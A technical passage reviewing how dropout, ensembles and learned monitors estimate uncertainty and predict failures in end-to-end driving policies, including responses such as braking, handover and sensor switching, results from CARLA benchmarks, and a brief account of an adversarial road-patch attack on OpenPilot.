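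*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) independently supports this. It weights a policy's errors on recorded data by uncertainty, then checks how well the weighted errors predict the closed-loop driving score. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.80.

Small ensembles were also faster than dropout, because running one network takes about as long as one dropout pass and fewer are needed. On a CPU, five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 took 17.7, while 32 dropout passes took 13.6 and 128 took 46.9. Dropout used 635 megabytes of memory and the ensemble of 50 used 1.37 gigabytes. The largest extra demand of an ensemble is training every network, which is easy for a small steering network but can be impractical for a large planner.

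### Training a network to predict failures

Another option is to train a separate network on examples of failure. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) divided about 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a driving network on the first part, a failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. The predictor needed its own data because a driving network makes unusually small errors on its training images.

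Hecker and colleagues defined failure as the driving network's output differing too much from the human driver's at some point in the next two seconds. The strictest definition allowed a difference of 5 degrees in steering wheel angle or 2 kilometres per hour in speed, and the loosest allowed 10 degrees or 5 kilometres per hour. They then calculated how many failures a human would prevent by taking over in the scenes with the highest predicted risk.

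For the same amount of human driving, the predictor removed more failures than dropout uncertainty or handing over at regular intervals. With a human driving 25% of the time, the reported safety gain over regular handovers was 19% under the strictest definition and 154% under the loosest. These gains seem to measure how many more failures remain with regular handovers than with the predictor. If so, the predictor removed about 37% and 70% of all failures, respectively, while regular handovers would remove 25%.

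These failures are disagreements on recorded data, so many would not have caused a crash. Hecker and colleagues note that the driving network often failed at intersections because it didn't know the planned route. A failure predictor can therefore score well by recognizing intersections, even if the car would have driven safely down either road.

The predictor's advantage over dropout isn't surprising, since it learned from labelled failures, which dropout doesn't need. But a trained predictor may miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training examples. A tester who plans to use one for sensor faults should hold back whole types of fault for testing, for example by training on mud and noise and testing on glare.

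### Comparisons on current planners

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to four planners: UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive. Its RiskMonitor is a small network that predicts whether a planned path will lead to a collision. Its inputs are the planner's internal descriptions of its own plan and of other road users. The better version, RiskMonitor-G, also receives where the other road users' predicted paths lie relative to the plan.

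On recorded nuScenes data, RiskMonitor-G had a significantly larger area under the ROC curve than dropout, deep ensembles and the other baselines on all four planners. When its threshold was set to catch half of the collisions, 46.5% to 63.1% of its alarms were correct, depending on the planner.

In a simulator built around dangerous situations, its precision with UniAD at the same detection rate was 95%. Just over half the samples were collisions, so the false alarm rate works out at about 2.7%. With the same detection and false alarm rates, precision would fall to about 16% if only 1% of samples were collisions.

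*EvoEye* (2026) describes a learned monitor for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. With a target false alarm rate of 5% in CARLA, its median warning time was 4.2 seconds on highways and 2.8 seconds in towns. If 1% of all frames were unsafe and the monitor caught every one, a 5% false alarm rate would still mean that only about 17% of flagged frames were unsafe.

A monitor may not need access to the planner's internals. Advani and colleagues trained one monitor on VAD's internal features and another on just 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the route command and the planned path. They counted a plan as a failure if its path was on average more than 2 metres from the recorded one. The monitor using internal features achieved an area under the curve of 0.868, and the one using the 24 numbers achieved 0.924. Combining the two sets of inputs brought no statistically clear improvement, even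 for failures that depend on other road users or the edge of the road, which the 24 numbers don't describe.

One plausible reason is speed, since a faster car travels farther in the same time and its path can be off by more metres. They didn't test dropout, but people who use it should make the same comparison. For a steering network, the simplest baseline is the size of the steering angle. If that predicts failures as well as the dropout variance does, the extra forward passes that dropout requires add nothing.

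Some recent studies measure the spread of a policy's own outputs. Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 simulated episodes into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. Failures, which included collisions, leaving the road and not reaching the goal, rose from 1.01% of episodes in the lowest group to 14.96% in the highest. They also used one set of maps to convert uncertainty into a failure probability and checked it on another set. Predicted and observed failure rates differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points. This is strong evidence that dropout uncertainty can identify difficult episodes. However, the study doesn't show how long before a failure the uncertainty rises, and its policies receive exact positions instead of camera images.

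*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a planner that generates 128 possible paths from different random starting points and uses the variance of their speeds as its measure of uncertainty. In the 100 most uncertain scenes from one CARLA test, the car collided seven times and behaved unsafely in nine other cases. The planner usually collides a little over once per kilometre, which would mean nearly 60 collisions in the whole test, so these scenes probably contained only about an eighth of them.

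*Centaur* (2025) reports a higher detection rate. Its best uncertainty measure identified 62.8% of the scenes in which a planner received a NAVSIM score of zero. The two results aren't directly comparable, because lowering the threshold would raise either detection rate but also produce more false alarms.

### The missing test with sensor noise

None of these failure-prediction studies adds known sensor noise and then checks whether uncertainty rises before the failures that the noise causes. Grewal and colleagues changed the simulated weather, and Cui and colleagues changed the town and the weather. Loquercio and colleagues added Gaussian noise, but they compared the uncertainty with steering errors on recorded images. Tao and colleagues trained their network's variance to increase with sensor damage, so a high variance indicates damaged input, which might not lead to a crash.

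A tester can fill this gap using the disturbances and closed-loop measures described earlier. The policy should drive the same routes at several calibrated noise levels, with enough runs at each level to produce both failures and safe drives. The tester should then calculate the area under the ROC curve separately for each level.

Combining the noise levels can make a useless monitor look good. Suppose a policy fails in 2 of 100 clean drives and 40 of 100 noisy ones, and its uncertainty is always 1 on clean images and 2 on noisy ones. The combined area is 0.79, slightly higher than the best result in the Oxford study. Within each noise level, the area is exactly 0.5 because the uncertainty is the same for failed and safe drives. The monitor only detects noise, which a much simpler check of the image could also detect.

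## Responding to high uncertainty

A high-uncertainty alarm makes driving safer only if the response to it is less dangerous than continuing as before. The car can slow down, stop, hand over control or rely on another sensor. Engineers can also use high uncertainty to decide which training data to collect. Any of these responses can go wrong even when the alarm is correct, and each has drawbacks when the alarm is false.

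Suppose a fraction P of alarms would be followed by a crash, and the response prevents a fraction e of those crashes but causes a new crash in a fraction c of all alarms. If the crashes are equally serious, the response reduces the risk only when

$$c < eP$$

If 3% of alarms are correct and braking prevents 90% of the crashes in those cases, braking has to cause a crash in fewer than 2.7% of alarms to prevent more crashes than it causes. Slowing gently on an empty street easily meets this limit, but an emergency stop in fast traffic might not. When real failures are rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct, so the response has to be gentler.

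| Response | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Slow down | The fault clears, or something corrects the error, in the time gained |
| Stop | The alarm comes early enough, and the car stops in a safe place |
| Hand over control | Whoever takes over has better information and enough time |
| Use another sensor | That sensor still works, and the software picks it over the faulty one |
| Collect training data | The uncertainty comes from missing data, and an expert can supply the right command |

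### Slowing down

Slowing down does not by itself keep a car in its lane. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle δ on a straight road, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by about

$$\frac{(vt)^2\tan\delta}{2L}$$

in t seconds. With the 1-degree error and 2.7-metre wheelbase used earlier, the drift at 10 metres per second is 1.29 metres after two seconds. At 5 metres per second it is only 0.32 metres after two seconds, but it reaches 1.29 metres after four. Since vt is the distance travelled, the car leaves its lane at the same point on the road at either speed.

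Slowing down gives the car more time to drive out of the glare, or a driver more time to take over. Independent steering errors also cancel more completely, because the policy sends more commands per metre. Halving the speed cuts the car's kinetic energy to a quarter, which makes a crash less severe if one does happen.

### Stopping before an obstacle

If the software and brakes take r seconds to react, and the car then brakes at a constant rate a, it travels vr + v²/(2a) before it stops. To prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle, the alarm has to come at least

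$$w=r+\frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before the car would have hit it. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 1.1 seconds at 10 metres per second and 2.8 seconds at 30. On a slippery road that halves the braking rate, the car needs 5.3 seconds at the higher speed. Averaging the uncertainty over several frames to reduce false alarms increases r.

Michelmore and colleagues tested automatic stopping in CARLA, in the same 2019 paper as the roundabout experiment. The car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle on a single road. Its warnings relied mainly on decision confidence, the probability that a random draw of the network's weights gives a steering command close to the one the car will use:

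$$\eta=P\left(|f_w(x)-u|\le\varepsilon\right)$$

Here u is the command the car will use, f_w(x) is the network's output with weights w, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as agreement. If ε is 1 degree, and half the draws give a steering command of 8 degrees left and half give 8 degrees right, the confidence is 0.5 if the car follows either group and zero if it uses the average.

| Warning | Condition | Response |
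|---|---|---|
| Severe | Confidence below 0.6 | Brake and tell the operator to take over |
| Standard | Confidence from 0.6 to just under 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Mutual information | Confidence of at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |

In an unfamiliar setting, these warnings raised the estimated safety from 0.00 to 0.90, with an error margin of 0.05. In the setting used for training, safety was 1.00 and the car never stopped to ask for help. This second result matters because a car that always braked would also avoid the obstacle.

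The network in this test used variational inference, not Monte Carlo dropout. The two methods gave very different results at the roundabout, so the 0.90 can't be taken as an estimate for dropout.

Michelmore and colleagues also chose the thresholds by simulating similar runs without the warning system and observing how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle. They prefer this to using recorded data because another controller may reach different situations. But because the thresholds came from similar runs, the test shows little about other obstacles or roads, where uncertainty might rise later or not at all.

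The confidence is an estimate from a limited number of draws. If the true value is 0.65, an estimate from 20 draws has a standard error of 0.11, which is too large to separate 0.6 from 0.7 reliably. With 128 draws, the standard error is 0.04. A tester who copies these thresholds but uses fewer draws will see the car switch between warnings at random.

### Needless stops

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that emergency braking can make the ride uncomfortable and cause rear-end collisions if it happens too often. It also describes a milder option, in which a simple rule-based system keeps the car in its lane when confidence is low.

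*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* measures the benefits and drawbacks of braking. Its planner, EnDfuser, generates the 128 possible paths mentioned earlier with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path in a few steps. All the paths come from one network, so this "ensemble" is not a deep ensemble. The car normally follows one of these paths, but with an optional safety rule, it brakes whenever the variance of the paths' speeds exceeds a threshold.

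The researchers tested the rule on two CARLA benchmarks. LAV uses two towns that were not in the training data, while Longest6 has longer routes and denser traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. These are the results with a variance threshold of 0.4:

| | LAV, no rule | LAV, with rule | Longest6, no rule | Longest6, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
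| Driving score | 76.4 | 78.1 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Route completion | 98.7% | 98.9% | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| Timeout rate | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

LAV's score rose by 1.7 points, or 2.2% of its original value, though the paper reports the gain as 1.7%. On Longest6, the car collided less often but ran out of time more often, so its score fell.

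These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The LAV scores had standard deviations of 5 and 4 points over 27 evaluations. The gain would be only about 1.4 standard errors if the evaluations were independent, but they came from just three trained networks per version. A lower threshold of 0.3, which makes the car brake more often, left the Longest6 collision rate at 1.11.

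It is also unclear how often the rule took effect. According to the paper, fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 Longest6 frames had a variance above 0.4. That would be fewer than seven frames, which could hardly explain the lower collision rate. The intended figure may be 0.001 as a proportion, or about 700 frames.

The study compared the braking rule with driving more slowly all the time. On LAV, slower driving achieved a similar gain in driving score but caused more timeouts. The researchers take this as evidence that the rule brakes mainly in dangerous situations. Any test of uncertainty-based braking should include this comparison, because slower driving can reduce collisions even if the uncertainty estimates are meaningless.

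### Handing over control

How high to set the handover threshold depends on how quickly someone else can take over. *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, 2018) used software to find the threshold by trial and error. A dropout network steered a simulated one-fifth-scale car from camera images. When the network's total uncertainty exceeded the threshold, a conventional controller took over, using the car's state, including its position and speed, instead of the camera.

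The search works as follows:

1. Draw several candidate thresholds from a normal distribution.
2. Test each one in a run where something unfamiliar appears, such as a new obstacle.
3. Give one point for every time step in which the network drives, and a bonus of T points for success, where T is the number of steps in a full run.
4. Keep the thresholds with the highest totals, fit a new normal distribution to them, and repeat.

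The score includes points for letting the network drive. Without them, the best threshold would be zero, and the conventional controller would always be in charge. A successful run scores at least T and a failed run at most T, so the search favours the latest handover that still succeeds.

This leaves almost no safety margin. It also suits a controller that updates its commands 40 to 60 times a second rather than a person who may be looking elsewhere. The method succeeded in the driving simulation, but Lee and colleagues report that the uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". In a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart, the uncertainty was extremely sensitive to the colour of an unfamiliar object in the image. A threshold learned with one kind of obstacle may therefore be wrong for another.

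For a human driver, the reaction time r in the stopping formula includes looking up, understanding the scene and acting. If this takes four seconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 120 metres before the driver responds. Stopping then requires a warning 6.5 seconds before the collision, but EvoEye's median warning time on highways was 4.2 seconds. The car therefore has to start braking, or at least stay in its lane, while it waits for the driver. This is why the car in the obstacle experiment also brakes when it issues a severe warning.

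False alarms are a bigger problem when a person has to respond. A monitor that flags 1% of safe one-second windows would trigger about 36 needless takeover requests an hour.

### Switching to another sensor

In a companion study, *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, Lee, Wang and colleagues drove a real one-fifth-scale car around an oval track with three networks. One used satellite positioning and other measurements of the car's motion, another the left camera, and the third the right camera. Each network gave a steering command and a total variance that combined dropout variance with a learned data variance. The car followed the network with the lowest variance. The system used ten dropout passes and ran at 20 commands a second.

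Picking one network, instead of averaging their commands, avoids the problem of left and right cancelling out.

The researchers disturbed the position data by making the car appear to be outside the track, and the camera images by adding rows of grey bars. Each network could drive alone until the battery ran out if its input was clean. With the disturbance, each one crashed promptly in all ten of its tests. The combination completed 51 laps without a failure, in three runs of 17 laps. This table shows how often the car followed each network:

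| Network | No disturbance | Position data disturbed | Left camera disturbed | Both cameras disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning | 73.4% | 22.7% | 72.5% | 83.6% |
| Left camera | 13.9% | 42.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Right camera | 12.7% | 34.6% | 17.5% | 8.3% |

The car clearly switched away from bad position data, and the position network's uncertainty rose by orders of magnitude. The evidence for cameras is weaker, because the grey bars only doubled the left camera network's uncertainty and its share of the driving fell by less than four percentage points. The disturbances were intermittent, so some of the remaining use was on clean images. The car already relied mostly on positioning in normal conditions, which probably explains much of its robustness to camera faults.

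Only 18 of the 51 laps included a disturbance. If the laps were independent, completing all 18 without a failure would still be compatible with a 15% failure rate per disturbed lap. The paper also doesn't report a test with the position data and both cameras disturbed at once.

A position outside the track is an easy fault to detect, because the training data contained nothing like it. An error of half a metre would still place the car on the track, so the positioning network's uncertainty could stay low while its steering was wrong. Choosing the network with the lowest variance would then favour the faulty sensor. The same happens if one network tends to output smaller variances than the others. A tester should therefore include small, plausible errors and compare each network's variance with its actual steering errors.

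A car with only one camera can't switch to another sensor, but its software can alter the image. Tai, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective*, trained a driving network in three weather conditions in CARLA and tested it in heavy rain. Another network converted each rainy image into several versions that resembled the training weather. The driving network produced a command for each version, and the car used the one with the lowest learned data uncertainty. They report better driving than earlier methods, especially among moving traffic. But the conversion can't restore a lane line that the camera never recorded, and a version might have low uncertainty because the conversion removed something important.

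### When the backup has the same fault

A second camera is little help if it sits behind the same muddy windshield. Lee and colleagues point out that identical backups are vulnerable to the same faults, while different kinds of backup make it harder to decide which should take priority.

Suppose a main sensor and its backup each fail on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as fog or a loose power cable, both fail on about one trip in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Testing one sensor fault at a time will not reveal this risk, so the tests also need to include faults that affect both sensors at once.

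*AutoAgent0* (2026) uses a rule-based check on the main policy's plans and switches to a recovery policy if none passes. This fallback doesn't depend on a rise in uncertainty. However, any such check needs correct information about the road. If mud on a sensor hides a parked car from both the main policy and the check, a path through the car can pass.

### Training for the loss of a sensor

Switching to the remaining sensors helps only if the policy can drive with them. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) prepared a policy for this by removing whole sensors at random during training, a method they call Sensor Dropout. The method doesn't measure uncertainty.

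Their policy used measurements of the car's state, laser distances and camera images. Three sensors have seven possible combinations with at least one working, and training began with all seven equally likely. Ordinary dropout applied to whole sensors would sometimes remove all three, so the method excludes that case. It also scales up the remaining data. If sensor i supplies K_i values, and δ_i is 1 when the sensor is on and 0 when it is off, the scaling factor is

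$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i \delta_i K_i}$$

The camera supplied 87.9% of the values entering the shared part of the network, so losing it multiplies the remaining values by about 8.3. An additional training loss penalizes differences between the commands produced from different sensor combinations, which should reduce the jerk when a sensor fails.

Liu and colleagues trained the policy in a racing simulator without other cars, using reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards. Gaussian sensor noise lowered the policy's score by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for a system of three single-sensor policies and a learned selector. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Sensor Dropout, because the two systems also combine their sensors differently.

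Separate tests with missing sensors provide better evidence. A policy trained with the same sensors but no dropout drove poorly when some were missing. Ordinary dropout of units helped, but Sensor Dropout helped more. The policy trained with Sensor Dropout could drive without the camera and laser, but its remaining measurements included the car's position and direction relative to the centre of the track. A real car without such measurements might lack the information it needs to steer.

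These tests also assumed that the system had already identified the failed sensor and removed its data. A frozen camera that still sends normal-looking images would not meet this condition. When all sensors were working, final performance was slightly lower with Sensor Dropout training than without it.

*Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) tested the loss of a depth camera on a flying robot. In one real-world test, the robot stopped moving forward, turned about 180 degrees until another camera faced its target, and then continued. A car on a motorway can't do this, so its sensors need enough overlap for it to keep driving when one fails.

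### Reducing the weight of damaged data

Sensor Dropout removes a whole sensor, although mud may cover only part of the image. The fusion method of Tao and colleagues instead weights each region of the camera and lidar data separately. The weight A of a region depends on its learned variance V and on the overall trust t in that sensor:

$$A=(0.15+0.7\,t)\,e^{-\eta V}$$

The constant η is positive and learned in training. The trust values of the two sensors add to 1. Suppose η is 0.5, a clean region has a variance of 1, and a muddy region has a variance of 6. The exponential factor is then 0.61 for the clean region and 0.05 for the muddy one, so the muddy region has about a twelfth as much influence as the clean one.

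Tao and colleagues tested the method on Longest6 with faults that lasted the whole route. They compared it with TransFuser, an established driving network that combines camera and lidar data but doesn't adjust for damage.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser driving score | Variance-guided driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The gains are large and consistent, but each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points. If these deviations describe the variation between runs, none of the three differences is conclusive on its own. Tao and colleagues also didn't compare their scores with four other fusion methods designed for bad weather or faulty sensors, because a fair comparison would have required matching the training and test set-ups.

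The variance rose to at least 3.2 times its normal level for 12 of the 13 kinds of fault. The exception was a colour shift, which raised it to 1.1 times normal. A complete loss of the camera signal raised the variance to 37.5 times normal but reduced the camera's trust value by only 0.11, compared with 0.47 for a loss of the lidar signal.

The two trust weights always add up to 1, so they show which sensor is better but not whether either is good enough. When both sensors were damaged in a separate test, the lidar's weight fell sharply while the camera's kept rising. The network also outputs an uncertainty for the whole planned path, which a controller could use to stop the car in such cases. All these uncertainties come from trained outputs, not dropout, so the driving scores don't show how well dropout would work for this purpose.

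### Collecting data where the network is uncertain

Uncertainty can also guide training. An existing method called DAgger collects examples of situations missing from an expert's recordings. The network drives some of the time, and the expert supplies the correct command for every situation the network reaches. DAgger then adds these examples to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the process.

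Letting a partly trained network drive is dangerous, however. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, use Monte Carlo dropout to decide when the expert should drive instead. They run the network N times and calculate the share of outputs a_j within a distance τ of the expert's command a*:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{|a_j-a^*|\le\tau\right\}$$

The indicator function **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the share is at least a chosen value p, the car uses the network's average output. Otherwise it uses the expert's command.

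In the earlier example, the five steering angles were 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.1 degrees. If the expert steers 2.0 degrees, τ is 0.5 degrees and p is 0.6, all five outputs are close enough, so the network drives. With mud on the lens, the outputs were -3, 6, 1, 4 and 2.5 degrees. Only the last is close enough, so the expert drives. Both sets average 2.1 degrees, so a rule that compared only the average with the expert's command would have let the network drive with the muddy lens too.

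In the driving test, a simulated car had to leave a room 100 metres wide through a 20-metre exit. The network received 100 noisy lidar distances, while the expert knew the car's exact position. Menda and colleagues found that their method was as safe during training as letting the expert drive all the time, and that the network learned better than with any of the other methods they tested. When they reduced τ or raised p, the expert drove more often and the network learned less. The test used a small network in a very simple environment, so the result may not carry over to steering from camera images.

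New data help most when the uncertainty comes from gaps in the training set. If mud completely hides the lane line from the camera, an expert who can see the road may still supply the correct command, but the image lacks the information the policy needs to predict it. Such examples are better used to train a fault detector, or to teach a policy with several sensors to rely on the clean ones.

The rule also needs the expert's command at every step, which is available only during training. Once the car drives alone, a monitor can still measure how much the dropout passes disagree, but not how far they are from the right command. If all the passes agree on a wrong angle, the rule would have handed control to the expert during training, whereas a monitor based on disagreement would do nothing.

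## Failures that these tests miss

These tests miss confident errors, in which the dropout passes agree on a wrong steering angle. A policy can also pass every noise test and then fail on the road because the scene has changed, someone has altered the road surface to mislead it, or the simulator left out something that matters in the real world.

### Four combinations of driving and uncertainty

Stocco and colleagues tested three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, on a one-sixteenth-scale car and in a simulator built to match it. The simulated car finished its lap without leaving the track in 86 test conditions, such as a particular level of blur. They split these conditions into two groups, above and below the median dropout uncertainty measured in the simulator, then compared them with how the physical car drove under the same conditions.

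| Physical car | Low uncertainty in the simulator | High uncertainty in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 40 conditions | 21 conditions |
| Left the track | 4 conditions | 21 conditions |

The car left the track in half of the high-uncertainty conditions and in 9% of the low-uncertainty ones. Dropout was therefore useful for choosing which conditions to test on the car. Testing only the 42 high-uncertainty conditions would have found 21 of the 25 failures, compared with about 12 for 42 conditions picked at random.

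Stocco and colleagues put the severe failures missed this way at "just 5%", which is four out of all 86 conditions. But the physical car left the track and couldn't return in only 21 conditions, so the four missed ones are 19% of the severe failures. (They also put the time saved at about 13 hours. At their stated average of five minutes per test, skipping 44 tests saves less than four.)

The four failures in the low-uncertainty column may not be confident errors. Each network design was trained twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, and the networks that left the track were not the ones used to measure the uncertainty in the table. The self-play study by Marvi and colleagues avoids this problem because the same policy drove and supplied the uncertainty. About 1% of the episodes in its lowest-uncertainty tenth still failed, more than 100 in total.

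### Why all the passes can agree on a wrong angle

If y is the right steering angle, the average squared error of the dropout passes has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+s^2$$

The dropout variance s² measures only how much the passes differ from each other. Suppose the road is straight and five passes give 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 degrees. The standard deviation is only 0.06 degrees, even though the car is steering 4 degrees to one side.

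These tests can miss a mistake in the trained network that all the dropout passes share. An ensemble helps if the mistake depends on the networks' random starting weights, but much less if it comes from the training data, because every network learned from the same recordings.

A misleading cue can also keep the uncertainty low. If traffic cones always accompanied a lane change in training, the network can learn to change lanes when it sees cones, whether or not anything blocks the road. A misplaced cone is still a familiar object, so nearly every dropout pass may respond to it the same way. NVIDIA's networks similarly relied on distortions in simulated images.

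Sometimes the relevant object never reaches the features that the network uses. Let x be an image with an obstacle and x′ the same image without it. If the early layers do not respond to the obstacle, then

$$f_t(x)=f_t(x') \quad \text{for every pass } t$$

and the mean and the variance are both the same as on an empty road. Darkness can have a similar effect, since inputs that no longer activate a unit add almost nothing to the dropout variance.

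A tester can check for this last cause by editing the obstacle out of an image and running both versions with the same units switched off. If the outputs match in every pass, the obstacle had no effect on the steering. If they differ but both are wrong, the network has detected something and responded badly to it. The tester can check a suspected cue in the same way, by removing the cone and leaving the obstacle.

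### Uncertainty under distribution shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues compared dropout, deep ensembles and other methods on classification tasks as the test data moved further from the training data. One test used Hendrycks and Dietterich's image corruptions at increasing severity. They measured calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 90% confidence, for example, are right about 90% of the time. All the methods gave worse uncertainty estimates as the shift increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not guarantee good calibration on shifted ones. Ensembles generally performed best under shift, and about five networks were often enough.

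Uncertainty can rise under a distribution shift and still be too low. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% while its average confidence falls only from 95% to 80%, it becomes overconfident by 30 percentage points. An alarm threshold chosen on clean images may miss many of the new errors.

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks, each of which rates how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. One version of their planner scores each path by the lowest rating any network gives it, and the car takes the path with the highest score. If only one network gives a dangerous path a low rating, that can be enough to rule the path out.

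An ensemble planner reportedly detected and recovered from some distribution shifts in unfamiliar CARLA scenes, such as roundabouts and hills. Another version queried an expert when uncertainty was too high and learned from the answer. The method depends on at least one network giving a bad path a low rating, so it cannot catch a mistake that all the networks share.

Neither study covers the larger planners of 2025 and 2026. A policy that scores perfectly in familiar conditions can also fail badly when conditions change. The dropout network, for example, handled the roundabout at clear noon but failed in the rain.

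### Changed scenes in Fail2Drive

Most CARLA benchmarks test policies on the kinds of scene they were trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes to measure how changing the scene affects driving. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic, but one contains something absent from ordinary CARLA training data, such as an animal crossing the road or a car parked at an odd angle. The pairs cover 17 kinds of change. A rule-based driver with full information from the simulator checks that the routes can be completed.

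They tested seven learned driving models, running each with three random seeds. The table shows the share of routes completed successfully.

| Model | Input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
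| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | Full simulator information | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% of their original values, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of change. For the four models that drove well on ordinary routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean of the driving score and success rate. It fell by 53.6% when the scene required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road, by 33.6% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 7.2% when the car only had to slow down or stop for something that looked different.

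The 53.6% reflects both unfamiliarity and added difficulty, because the ordinary route in several of these pairs has no obstacle. The rule-based driver's high success rate shows that the changed routes can be completed, but not that they are as easy for a learned model as the ordinary ones.

Smaller changes give clearer evidence. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at construction sites but zero without the cones, even though the large warning sign remained and the simulator gave the model the exact position of every object. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero without the main warning sign. Both models had apparently learned to respond to one part of a construction site instead of to the blocked lane.

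In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and even identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ also failed, despite having lidar, which measures the wall's distance whatever is printed on it. The picture can't be the only reason for the failures, because one of the walls had a plain brick texture. (A harmonic mean of zero means that no run succeeded, not that the car made no progress.)

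Adding pixel noise to ordinary routes could not have produced these failures. Noise makes a construction site harder to see, but it does not remove only the cones or require the car to wait for a minute at a blocked road. PlanT 2.0 doesn't use camera images, so pixel noise cannot affect it, yet its success rate fell the most. A model with perfect sensors can still fail if it responds to the wrong part of the scene.

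Stickers and snow on stop signs come closest to a sensor perturbation, since they hide part of the picture as dirt on a lens would. They had little effect on three of the four models. SimLingo's stopping violations rose from 6% to 33% of these scenarios. It still recognized the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

Gerstenecker and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, so their results do not show which failures were confident. They interpret a 10% drop in the speed of PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo around harmless objects as a sign of uncertainty, but a model could also have learned to slow down there. Running dropout or an ensemble on the same paired routes would settle the question. If the car crashed on the changed route while the spread of the predictions stayed as low as on the ordinary route, that would be direct evidence of a confident error. Both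 routes have the same road and traffic, so a higher spread on the changed route could not come from a tighter bend.

### Deliberate attacks

Random and deliberate disturbances of the same size can have very different effects. In the earlier calculation for PilotNet, a pattern that follows the gradient at every pixel changes the steering by 199 times the standard deviation of the change from independent noise. The largest change in 1,000 random draws is typically a little over three standard deviations, so passing 1,000 noise tests is almost no evidence that the policy can handle the worst pattern. A pattern on a real road has less effect than this limit because it covers only part of the image and has to work from many distances. However, it can push the car the same way in frame after frame.

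In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues measured uncertainty during an adversarial attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that detects lane lines and plans a path between them. The attack was a grey patch on the road that looks like ordinary dirt to a human driver. In a simulator at 20 metres per second, it moved the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to take it out of its lane.

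Jiao and colleagues estimated two kinds of uncertainty at 192 points along the lane lines in every frame. They estimated data uncertainty from the network's predicted variance and model uncertainty from 20 passes with a dropout rate of 0.2. The two were usually about the same size, and both were relatively large as the car approached the patch. OpenPilot's own confidence score also dropped sharply there but stayed fairly stable on normal roads and under noise that had little effect on the car.

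This attack is therefore a case of unsafe driving with high uncertainty, which a monitor could have flagged. When Jiao and colleagues used the uncertainty to plan a more cautious path and made the car brake when confidence was low, the sideways movement fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 metres. This reduction can't be attributed to dropout alone, because they changed the planner, the steering controller and the speed at the same time.

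The measurements cover selected frames and don't include how often an alarm would go off on normal roads. The patch was also designed to move the car, not to keep the uncertainty low. Uncertainty rose under this attack, but the measurements don't show that it would rise as much, or at all, under another.

### From the simulator to a physical car

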